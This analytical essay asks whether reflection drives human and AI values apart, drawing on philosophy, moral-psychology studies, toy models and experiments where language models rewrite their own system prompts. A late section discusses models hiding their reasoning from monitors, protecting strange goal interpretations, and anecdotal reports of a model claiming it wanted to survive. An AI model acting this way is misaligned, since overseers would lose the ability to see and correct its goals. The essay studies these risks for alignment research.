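### Rules that agree on everyday cases

Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Slate Star Codex, how reflection could drive values apart, starting with the example of happiness. Scandinavians rate their lives most highly, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and people in African countries are the most likely to find their lives meaningful, so which group is happiest depends on what "happiness" means. Alexander suggests that children learn the word from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These examples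 fit several definitions, so one child may come to connect happiness with how people judge their lives and another with how much positive emotion they feel. Both will say that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of such questions and never discover that they mean different things, unless someone asks them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality is a set of rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, because their theories have to fit the same familiar cases. The theories diverge when taken to extremes. He says utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories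 to train lines around San Francisco. The Red and Green lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers who stay on that stretch can take either train. Beyond it, the Red line goes to Richmond and the Green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

More ordinary examples than his caricatures work the same way. Say that Priya judges a population by its total happiness and Tom judges it by its average. In a village with a fixed population of 1,000, any medical treatment that raises the total also raises the average, so Priya and Tom rank treatments identically. Then they gain the power to decide how many people will exist. One plan would create 1,000 people with a happiness of 8 each, and another would create 10,000 people with a happiness of 3 each. Priya prefers the larger population because its total is 30,000 rather than 8,000, and Tom prefers the smaller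 one because its average is 8 rather than 3.

Priya and Tom's values already differed, and new options exposed the difference without changing either person's mind, so the example supports value fragility more than non-convergent reflection. Alexander's argument applies more directly to reflection by people who haven't yet settled on a rule. He says that, by his intuitions, he should follow the Red Line and the Green Line at once, and that either destination repels him because it is so far from the other. If two people in his position each had to pick a line, they couldn't use the everyday cases they agree about to decide which.

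They might decline to pick one. Some of Alexander's readers suggested sticking to actions that are right under several moral theories. Another reader replied that this is good advice for anyone who can't reshape the world, but that a god designing an afterlife would have to choose. Omar would be in a similar position if he controlled the future, although he could divide the universe among several ideals or leave most of it alone.

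### Free parameters

Even people who pick the same theory have to settle its free parameters, which are questions about value that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. One is whether contentment or exhilaration is the best experience. Forethought lists several more: what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides how well lives go, how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and how quickly each good loses value as the amount of it grows.

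A shared human psychology may do little to settle which experiences are best. Computers could support a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had, including some that no human could have without becoming someone else. Forethought says that relying on shared preferences to pick out the best of these is like expecting two people to find the same needle in "an astronomical haystack".

Small chances of disagreement add up when there are many questions. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With 50 questions, the chance falls to about half of 1 per cent. But the answers may not be independent, since two people who both love simplicity might agree on many of them. People can also answer a question differently and still be happy with each other's ideal futures, as the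 example of Ruth and Omar with diminishing returns showed.

Reflection also involves choices about procedure, such as whether to drop an intuition or a principle when they clash, and how far to move from one's present views. Forethought points out that a subjectivist can't easily settle these choices by appealing to the objectively correct procedure. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to follow an objective procedure over the one she prefers.

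Noticing that a parameter is free might also make people's values converge. If Ruth realised that she favoured contentment only because of an accident of temperament, she might decide to value exhilaration as well, and Omar might decide to value contentment too. But people don't always give up a preference when they learn that it is arbitrary. Daniel knows he could easily have met and loved someone else, and he still loves his partner.

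### Many places to stop

If consistency and facts leave so much open, reflection could lead to many different sets of values. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, makes this point by contrasting values with beliefs. An agent with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, so it keeps getting evidence of its mistakes, and agents who study the same world have a reason to end up with similar beliefs. But wanting the wrong thing doesn't by itself make any prediction fail, so Yudkowsky concludes that a reflective agent could consistently settle on any of many utility functions.

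In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it will try to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But when it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it finds that having the desire leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it sees nothing to fix.

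This shows that reflection can have many end points, but similar agents might still reach the same one, just as two marbles released a millimetre apart in a landscape with a thousand valleys will usually roll into the same valley. To conclude that similar agents would diverge, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that small differences have large effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six. These people doubt that the same thought would have come to them later in the week, or had the same effect, if something had prevented it that day. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that means can turn into ends. Someone who drives to the same grocery shop a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. In MIRI's *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making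 cognition aimable at all"* (2023), Soares predicts that the first AI minds will be tangles of crude mechanisms, and that their behaviour will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts.

The childhood stories are weak evidence. People may exaggerate the importance of a vivid memory. A child who missed one influential thought might also have reached the same philosophy by another route, and there is no way to test this.

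### Why only AIs?

*An even deeper atheism*, by Carlsmith, asks why this reasoning would apply to AIs and not to humans. People also have conflicting motives, which they have to reconcile without any correction from the world about what to want in the end. Humans start much closer to one another than to AIs, but it is unclear how close they have to be for reflection not to drive their values apart.

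In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent fixes whatever it currently regards as a flaw. When people feel torn between spite and harmony, the wiser ones may tend to choose harmony, because they have human feelings about which side of themselves to encourage. An AI might be torn between a drive to inflame people's delusions and a drive to make things up, and it would settle the conflict using other drives that were just as strange.

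But they don't think human feelings always lead to kindness. A serial killer who became more intelligent might only become more dangerous, and they expect that many more people would turn out badly if humans could edit their own brains. They compare this to drug addiction, in which each step makes the next harder to resist. On their account, humans have an advantage over AIs, but it is unclear whether it is large enough to make Ruth and Omar agree on what the best experience is.

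Carlsmith extends his point about one person at different ages to a conclusion he doesn't accept. Even indigestion might change Ruth's values slightly, so she could trust only the Ruth of this exact moment with the future. She could avoid this conclusion by questioning whether the future will involve such intense optimisation, whether slight differences matter so much, or whether reflection is so unconstrained, and Carlsmith thinks all three assumptions are open to doubt.

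One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that his reasoning would also make ordinary population growth bad for everyone already alive, since each new person has different values. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith's worry is about people with unlimited power, and that in everyday life one person's choices don't tend to leave a random stranger worse off by the stranger's own standards. Carlsmith similarly says that people live together partly by arranging things so that they never find out what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators.

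### Order effects

Some experiments suggest that people's moral judgements depend on accidents, such as the order in which they read cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 73 per cent of philosophers who read a case like Push first gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of those who read a case like Switch first.

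Schwitzgebel (2012) explains that people who read Switch first tend to approve of diverting the boxcar. They then condemn Push despite its similarity to Switch. People who read Push first also condemn it, but many then judge Switch more harshly to match their verdict on Push.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect is often taken to imply that Push is worse than Switch, because the hiker's death is a means of saving the five and not a side effect. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. This could matter more than a changed verdict about one case, because people use their principles to judge later cases.

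A larger follow-up confirmed the effect on cases but not on this principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 45 per cent of those who read Push before Switch rated the two equally, compared with 24 per cent of those who read Switch first. But philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at about the same rate whichever order they read the cases in.

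The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were affected as much as the rest. Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In a disaster case, 79 per cent chose a risky plan over a safe one when the options described how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

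Later evidence is slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five effects of this kind and found that philosophers' choices about risk still depended on whether outcomes were described in terms of people being saved or people dying. In another scenario, a man could make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were significantly more willing to approve if the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than if it mentioned the fisherman being killed, but philosophers were not. The philosophers' advantage here may be due to chance, since the researchers didn't correct for testing several effects.

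Only lasting effects would show that reflection is path dependent, meaning that where it ends depends on the order or manner in which people meet the considerations. These findings are often treated as evidence of path dependence, but the effects may be temporary. Two critics, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, doubted that reading a pair of dilemmas would have a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agreed. He thinks philosophers' opinions are unstable, so one occasion may push them one way and the next may push them back. If such influences cancel out over years of thought, they won't affect anyone's final values.

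An accident has a lasting effect only if people build on it, for example by adopting a principle and then using it to judge everything else. The evidence that people do this is mixed. The 2015 study didn't reproduce the result about double effect, but it found that philosophers' views on another principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on which dilemmas they had just read. Nobody has followed philosophers long enough to see whether such changes grow or fade.

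### Some simple models

In a simple model, we can calculate exactly whether small differences in values grow or fade. Suppose a position on a line represents each person's values, and Ruth and Omar start 0.01 apart. The table below uses illustrative numbers to show the gap between them after 50 rounds of reflection under four rules.

| What happens in each round | Gap after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks by a tenth | 0.00005 |
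| The gap grows by a tenth | 1.17 |
| Each person takes a random step | About 0.1 |
| Each person moves a tenth of the way to a shared point, then takes a random step | About 0.03 |

In the first two rows, the gap after *n* rounds is 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ and 0.01 × 1.1ⁿ. Raising the multiplier slightly, from 0.9 to 1.1, makes the final gap more than 20,000 times as large. A gap might shrink if each round corrected some of the mistakes that separate two people, and grow if people judged each new argument by the views they already held, as may have happened in the like-minded groups in Colorado.

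The third row is a version of Forethought's comparison of reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, but they may end up very far apart if they each walk 100 miles. Forethought thinks people have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is like the closeness of walkers who have just set off.

In the model, the random steps are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the gap they produce after *n* rounds is

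0.01 × √(2*n*),

which is 0.1 after 50 rounds and 1.0 after 5,000. People who can rewrite their own minds, or who take advice from AI systems with different training, may take larger steps. If each step were ten times as large, the gap would typically reach 1.0 after only 50 rounds.

But a random walk assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back. With such a pull, in the last row, the gap stays at about 0.03 however long they walk. A shared psychology might provide a pull like this, and so might moral truth, if it exists and people can recognise it. The random walk alone therefore doesn't show that reflection drives people apart.

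A different kind of model has two end points. Let people start evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1, and let reflection move everyone who starts below 0.9 to 0 and everyone else to 1. Before reflection, the average gap between two random people is 0.33. Afterwards, two people differ only if they started on opposite sides of 0.9, which has a probability of

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

When they do differ, the gap is 1, so the average gap is also 0.18. Reflection has removed almost half of the average disagreement. But if Ruth starts at 0.89 and Omar at 0.91, reflection widens the gap between them from 0.02 to 1.

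So reflection can reduce disagreement overall and still separate people whose values were nearly identical. A study that measured only the average gap would correctly find convergence, but it wouldn't tell Ruth whether a dividing line runs between her and Omar. The change in the average gap also depends on where the line is. If it were at 0.5, the average gap would rise from 0.33 to 0.5.

Cases like Ruth and Omar's are rare in this model. Of the pairs who start 0.02 apart, about 98 per cent end up with identical values and 2 per cent at opposite ends. Non-convergent reflection is therefore false in the model with two end points, but it is true of the random walk, where hardly any pair ends up in exactly the same place.

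### Choosing a steadier procedure

Ruth might notice that she is close to a dividing line and choose a procedure that is less sensitive to it. She could look for such lines by running many of the simulated reflections that Forethought expects, with different starting points and methods. If tiny changes to her starting point kept reversing the result, she would learn that relying on a single run was little better than picking a result at random.

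Suppose Ruth and Omar each run a huge number of reflections in the model with a line at 0.9. Each person's runs start from positions that vary around that person's own, with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 42 per cent of Ruth's runs and 58 per cent of Omar's end at 1. If each adopts the majority result, they still end a full unit apart, but if each adopts the average, they end only 0.16 apart.

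Averaging may not be enough to give Ruth and Omar similar futures. If the end points stand for contentment and exhilaration, Ruth now gives exhilaration a weight of 0.42 and Omar 0.58. As Priya and Tom found with their islands, people who weight two goods differently may each build only the one they weight more heavily. Ruth and Omar would build similar futures if they also divided their resources in proportion to the results of their runs.

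People may not realise that they need a steadier procedure. The philosopher Regina Rini suggested that unstable judgements threaten philosophy less if philosophers know which ones are unstable. But the philosophers who reported stable opinions showed order effects as large as anyone's, and Schwitzgebel concludes that they mostly couldn't tell whether their judgements were stable. Simulations would be a better test than introspection, although they would reveal only the kinds of sensitivity that someone thought to look for.

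A procedure can also be steady without being good. Not reflecting at all is the steadiest procedure, and it would leave Ruth and Omar as far apart as they are now. Brainwashing everyone into loving paperclips would be just as steady, and it would end all disagreement. Ruth therefore needs another standard for choosing among steady procedures, and Omar may not share it.

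## What language models do when they examine or rewrite their own values

Researchers can run many identical copies of a language model, so they can have it reflect repeatedly from the same starting point and see where it ends up each time, which they can't do with Ruth. They can also give the copies different instructions and compare different models. Most such experiments so far show what models say about their values, and it is harder to find out which values they pursue.

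### Models that write their own instructions

A system prompt is a text that a language model receives before a conversation starts, usually to tell it what role to play and how to behave. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write and rewrite their own. Each run started with an empty prompt and went through the same loop:

1. The model reads its current system prompt and any note from the version before it.
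2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It tests the draft by talking to a copy of itself that uses it.
4. It records what it found, then adopts the draft, discards it, or declares that no further change would help.

If the model adopted a draft, the loop began again from the new prompt. Stroganov normally allowed up to 20 rounds.

Each run used one of three instructions. In some runs the models had no goal and could do what they liked. In others they had to create a happier version of themselves, or a better one, and decide what "happier" or "better" meant. All three instructions made clear that stopping was acceptable. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows how many ended because the model chose to stop.

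| Model | No goal | Become happier | Become better | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

Whatever the instruction, the two Claude models always stopped and GPT-4o almost never did. Whether Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 stopped depended heavily on the instruction. The exact percentages are unreliable because each condition had only three runs. A technical limit cut off Grok-4's last three runs after 18 or 19 rounds, so it might have stopped if they had continued.

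Whether a model stopped revising its prompt had a lot to do with how critical it was of its own drafts. Claude Opus discarded 72 per cent of its drafts, while GPT-4o discarded less than 4 per cent. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop. GPT-4o described the change to version 50 of its prompt as a remarkable evolution, but it had mostly swapped adjectives, for example replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

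Stroganov tested whether such changes made any difference by taking questions the models had used in their own tests and generating new answers under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. Stroganov counted a preference only if it held when the order of the answers was reversed. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never had a consistent preference. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new prompt's three times. Claude Opus preferred the new prompt's answer in seven of ten comparisons, but most of those wins came from the first prompt it wrote. Against no prompt, the models' first prompts won only nine of 16 comparisons.

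A long process of self-revision needn't involve much reflection. Many of GPT-4o's rounds of revision may have changed only the wording, whereas each round of a random walk changes a person's values a little.

For another reason, Gemini-3 Pro also failed to settle. In one run on happiness, it described itself as the Weaver, who enjoys tying ideas together. It then switched to the Gardener, who helps ideas grow, and gave as its reason that a tapestry is dead. It next rejected the Gardener, who has to manage everything, and became the Resonator. A few rounds later it was the Weaver again. It described each step as progress, but its reflection showed no sign of reaching an end point.

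### What the models said they valued

Stroganov also compared the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o's runs, where it appeared in four. Other values were less widely shared. For example, the Claude models and GPT-5.1 often wrote that they should admit uncertainty, but the other three models rarely did. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value, even when it had no assigned goal.

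The models came from four companies, but they shared these values in their first prompts, before they had revised anything, so their agreement is not good evidence that reflection makes values converge. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without putting them through the loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. The models therefore seem to have written down values they would have stated anyway, and they probably agreed because their developers had all trained them to be helpful assistants.

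The shared values did not always survive revision. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its usual words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer included the word "helpful", but Sonnet may have been just as helpful as before. Similarly, a model may keep the word "honest" through 100 revisions without being honest.

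Unlike the case of Ruth and Omar, the experiment lets us compare how far apart two agents end up with how far apart two copies of one agent end up. For each pair of final prompts, Stroganov divided the number of kinds of value that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models, so copies of one model differed on about 41 per cent of the kinds of value that either mentioned, and different models on about 52 per cent. Most of the difference between two models would therefore also have appeared between two copies of one of them, although different instructions may account for part of it.

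The runs on happiness came closest to the dispute between Ruth and Omar, because each model had to decide what a good state of mind would be. GPT-4o and Grok-4 mostly wrote about contentment and playfulness, and the Claude models about curiosity, honesty and clarity. GPT-4o's writing also changed a lot. In an early version, it noted that, as an AI, it didn't feel emotions as humans do, but by the last rounds of the same run it was writing, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy." It is unclear whether its values had changed or only its style.

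This experiment changed only the models' prompts, not their weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how a model responds. However odd a prompt became, the same trained model wrote the next one, which may have pulled each version back towards the model's original habits. Such a pull would keep the differences between prompts small. An AI that could retrain itself might lose that pull, so even perfectly stable prompts would be weak evidence that its values would remain stable.

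### Does reasoning bring advice into line with stated values?

Ethics professors often don't do what they say people should do. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for a similar gap between the values language models state and the advice they give.

The study used 4,941 dilemmas that people might ask a chatbot about. For each one, a model rated ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, by whether good advice would encourage them, discourage them or do neither. The model also wrote advice, once straight away and once after reasoning through four steps. Another language model then judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The table shows how well the advice matched the first model's ratings on 500 of the dilemmas, scored from 0 to 1, where random answers get about 0.3.

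| Model | Advice written straight away | Advice written after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three models and slightly better for one. Rakshit and colleagues call the problem "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that appeals to principles without making behaviour follow them. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power while reasoning but then left them out of its advice, and it was more likely to keep security. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to make models sound safe and socially acceptable filter out the more self-interested values at the last step.

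But a more favourable explanation is that the models may sometimes have thought carefully and changed their minds. Suppose Daniel says that a friend should put his career first. He then thinks about the friend's situation for an hour, remembers that the friend's mother is dying, and advises him to turn down a job abroad. A score that compared this advice with Daniel's first opinion would count it as a failure. To test this explanation, researchers could ask the models to rate the values again after reasoning and compare the advice with the new ratings.

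Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system that checks a model's work against its stated values and rewrites it. Rewriting the finished advice worked better than rewriting the reasoning. This isn't very surprising, because rewriting the advice directly changed what was being scored.

A model's advice is also a limited guide to the values it pursues. A person may recommend security to a friend but take risks in their own life. An AI agent that manages money or runs experiments makes its own choices, which could follow its stated values more or less closely than its advice does.

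### Picking up the wrong pattern

If Ruth asked an AI to work out what she would value on reflection, it would have to start from what she has said and done. Suppose she has always chosen doctors who explain her treatment at length, and all of them were also family doctors. She may value understanding her options, or she may just like family doctors. Her past choices fit both explanations, but each explanation would lead the AI to a different recommendation if she had to choose between a specialist who explains treatment at length and a family doctor who explains nothing.

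In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 up to 40 choices in which a user always preferred one combination of a value and a surface feature to another. For example, the user might prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict the user's choice with the features swapped, between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice.

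On average, the models predicted only 30 per cent of the time that the user would stick to the value, whereas guessing would have given 50 per cent. Showing them more choices made no difference, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 25 per cent, apparently because the models focused on surface features in their explanations. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to only 33 per cent. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value for themselves.

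A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because some users care more about tone than about justice. The examples fit both patterns perfectly, like the stretch of track that two of Scott Alexander's train lines share. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the right prediction. But an assistant that sent the patient to the wrong doctor would serve her badly, and Ruth might lose much more. An AI extrapolating from her most contented days might give her a universe of beaches if she had spent them all by the sea. Omar, whose best days were in the mountains, could get a quite different universe from the same AI, even if he and Ruth cared about the same things.

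### Alignment that reflection might undo

An AI system is aligned if it has the aims that its developers intended. Some alignment researchers distinguish between reflective alignment, which is meant to last even if the system examines its values and resolves conflicts between them, and unreflective alignment, which is not meant to survive that process. Most current training aims at unreflective alignment. For example, developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably make it behave better in more situations, but they don't try to control what it would conclude after reflecting on morality at length.

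Unreflective alignment may be the more realistic aim. It comes in degrees, so a system could remain safe through an hour of reflection but not a year, and developers wouldn't have to get its values exactly right. But they would have to keep the system from thinking certain thoughts, which could be hard if its work requires similar ones.

An AI working on a long project has to notice when its approach is failing and reconsider what the work is for, just as a programmer who has spent three days on a bug should ask whether anyone needs the feature. An AI that gets good at this might go on to ask why it follows users' instructions at all. The worry that this habit will damage an AI's values depends on four claims: long tasks require the habit, it spreads from one kind of problem to many others, it leads the AI to examine its own values, and that examination makes them worse. If each claim had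 an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four are true.

People are a partial counterexample, since scientists often abandon failing experiments but seldom ask whether they should be scientists. This may be because their careers fail less often than their experiments. If people gave an AI problems so hard that most of its plans failed, it would have many more occasions to question its goals.

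An AI might also examine its goals in order to serve them better. The argument for goal preservation gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but not to leave them vague. Nobody has written down a language model's goals in full. They are implicit in its weights, and a capable model could reasonably try to work out what they are. It might imagine situations unlike anything in its training, such as being in charge of the world. It might conclude that being harmless means stopping people from taking risks, or that "following instructions" means obeying any text it reads. Such a model could have behaved impeccably until then, because in ordinary conversations these interpretations lead to much the same conduct as the intended ones.

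Training could lead a model to keep its goals or to question them. A model rewarded for finishing long tasks learns not to abandon them halfway, but it also learns to question its subgoals and to work out what an instruction really means. It may be hard to teach a model to reason well about every goal except its own highest ones. A model with a lasting memory would only have to reach a strange conclusion once, and it might then protect that conclusion as firmly as a realistic agent protects its utility function.

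There are also reasons to expect a kind model to stay kind. It would judge new readings of its goals by the values it already has, so if one reading involved controlling people, it might find that repellent and look for another. Developers can also monitor its written reasoning, although a model that knew this might learn to hide its thoughts. Kind ten-year-olds usually become kind adults, but their feelings and social instincts keep working while their opinions change, and language models may have nothing that plays the same role.

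Stroganov's experiment counts a little against the worry, because none of the six models wrote a hostile prompt when given the chance to reconsider what they were. But they mostly tested their drafts on everyday requests, where different values lead to the same behaviour. A model could run such tests for 100 rounds without finding out where its values diverge from its developers'. In the runs where the models tried to become better, everyday requests made up between 50 and 87 per cent of each model's test conversations. Ethically difficult cases made up 21 per cent for Claude Opus, 15 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 7 per cent or less for the other four.

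Long conversations may be riskier. Some users have reported that GPT-4o eventually told them it was conscious and wanted to survive. These reports are anecdotal, and the users may have unintentionally prompted these claims. A model playing a character who wants to survive may also do nothing to preserve itself.

### Would a partly aligned AI keep its values?

In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (June 2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of an online forum whether "partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection". All three work with Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Tidmarsh explained that a stable AI that shared 70 per cent of our values in 2030 would still have those values in 3030.

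The readers who commented gave very different reasons for their answers. One thought that researchers already had a decent outline of how to make such an AI stable, and that the result would depend on how carefully companies followed it. Another thought stability very unlikely, because AIs that keep learning on the job will often see someone sacrifice a principle for profit, and abstract reflection beforehand won't prepare them for this. A third said it mattered whether the AI reflected alone or among other agents, as it had for the voters in Dallas and Colorado. Anyone on the forum could comment, so these replies are more useful as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* also went to a panel of alignment researchers, but it had no question about reflection.

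One commenter pointed out that a stable AI could still be unsafe. If it held only 70 per cent of human values for a thousand years, it would lack the other 30 per cent all that time, which could be ruinous if values are fragile. An unstable AI might get worse, but it might also come to share the values it lacked. Tidmarsh mentioned that an AI might adopt the goal of being aligned as its own.

Another commenter rejected partial alignment. In his view, an AI either starts in a region from which reflection leads to good values or it doesn't, and a figure like 70 per cent describes only where it starts. This resembles the model of reflection with a dividing line at 0.9.

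Researchers could look for such dividing lines with a loop like Stroganov's. They could start some copies with a prompt that ranks honesty just above kindness and others with the reverse ranking, instead of starting every run with an empty prompt. They could then have the copies decide cases in which honesty and kindness conflict, and check whether the gap between the two groups grew larger than the gap between copies given the same prompt. To learn which values the models pursue, researchers would also have to give the models real choices before and after the loop and record what they did.

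## Predicting futures from nearly identical starting values

Suppose a forecaster knows that Ruth and Omar have almost the same values today, and that one of them will gain control of the future. Which one it is hardly matters for predicting next year, since either would fund the same hospitals. To predict the distant future, the forecaster needs to know where reflection would lead each of them, and also what else might determine the outcome before they finish reflecting or regardless of what they conclude.

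### Lock-in before reflection ends

Lock-in is an event after which the values that govern the future can no longer change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, powerful actors might end up with many different values before lock-in occurs. Afterwards, they are very likely to keep to a much smaller set, though they could still change their minds.

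In the past, rulers died and their successors often disagreed with them. With advanced AI, a government could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and give that AI control of the police and the army. If the government suspected that later versions of the AI had drifted from the original, it could reload the original and consult it, as if the US Supreme Court could consult Madison and Hamilton. People might also stop ageing, choose the values of their descendants, or make one of their own beliefs unshakeable.

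Leaders don't need all this technology at the start. If they can hold power for ten years, they can use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Waiting for the results of reflection is also risky for them, because someone with different values might take over in the meantime. Space could give them another reason to hurry, because if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them for good. Forethought estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

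William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the essay, expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, a forecaster should pay close attention to the values people have when lock-in happens. Omar's values on reflection would be a poor guide to the future if he locked in his present values this year, and a better one if he locked in a procedure for reflecting and a promise to follow its results.

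### Competition

Competition can also take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future and gives the example of agriculture. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Someone who knew exactly what the hunter-gatherers valued would not have predicted the spread of farming from their values.

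Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or defences strong enough for each power to ignore its rivals could prevent such a future. But even if competition ended, it might already have changed what the survivors want. For example, digital minds that can copy themselves might evolve to enjoy work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly.

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two problems that people often treat as one. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons and so have a reason to agree to stop. The second, which is harder, arises if some values give their holders an advantage. Values often don't give an advantage, because agents can copy each other's strategies. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could collect resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually made with them.

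Carlsmith's main exception is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody could persuade it to slow down and put the galaxy to another use, because it wants nothing else. Agents that spend less time reflecting might also have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

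Ruth and Omar could copy each other's strategies, so competition might not favour either of them. But a small difference in their values could matter if it affected how they compete. If people who love exhilaration are quicker to set off for new star systems, Omar's side might win for reasons unrelated to which experience is better. Locusts might also beat them both, in which case the forecaster would predict much the same future whether she was asked about Ruth or Omar.

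How likely this is depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders have it, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least from locusts. But a power strong enough to enforce those limits everywhere could become a tyranny, or stop people from learning and experimenting.

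### Wealth and patience

Growing wealth could reveal a difference in values that a forecaster could not have detected from people's earlier spending. In an earlier example, Omar spent his first £1 billion on himself and gave away everything above that. Suppose Ruth has the same habits, but gives to projects that promote contentment while he gives to projects that promote exhilaration. They spend identically when they have £500 million each, but when they have £10 billion each, they spend 90 per cent of it on different things.

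This happens because extra money goes to the aims that take longest to satisfy, but people may not behave like this. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that people today seem to divide their money in fairly fixed proportions between private aims and aims they share with others. If Omar always gave away 5 per cent of his money, becoming richer wouldn't change how he divided it.

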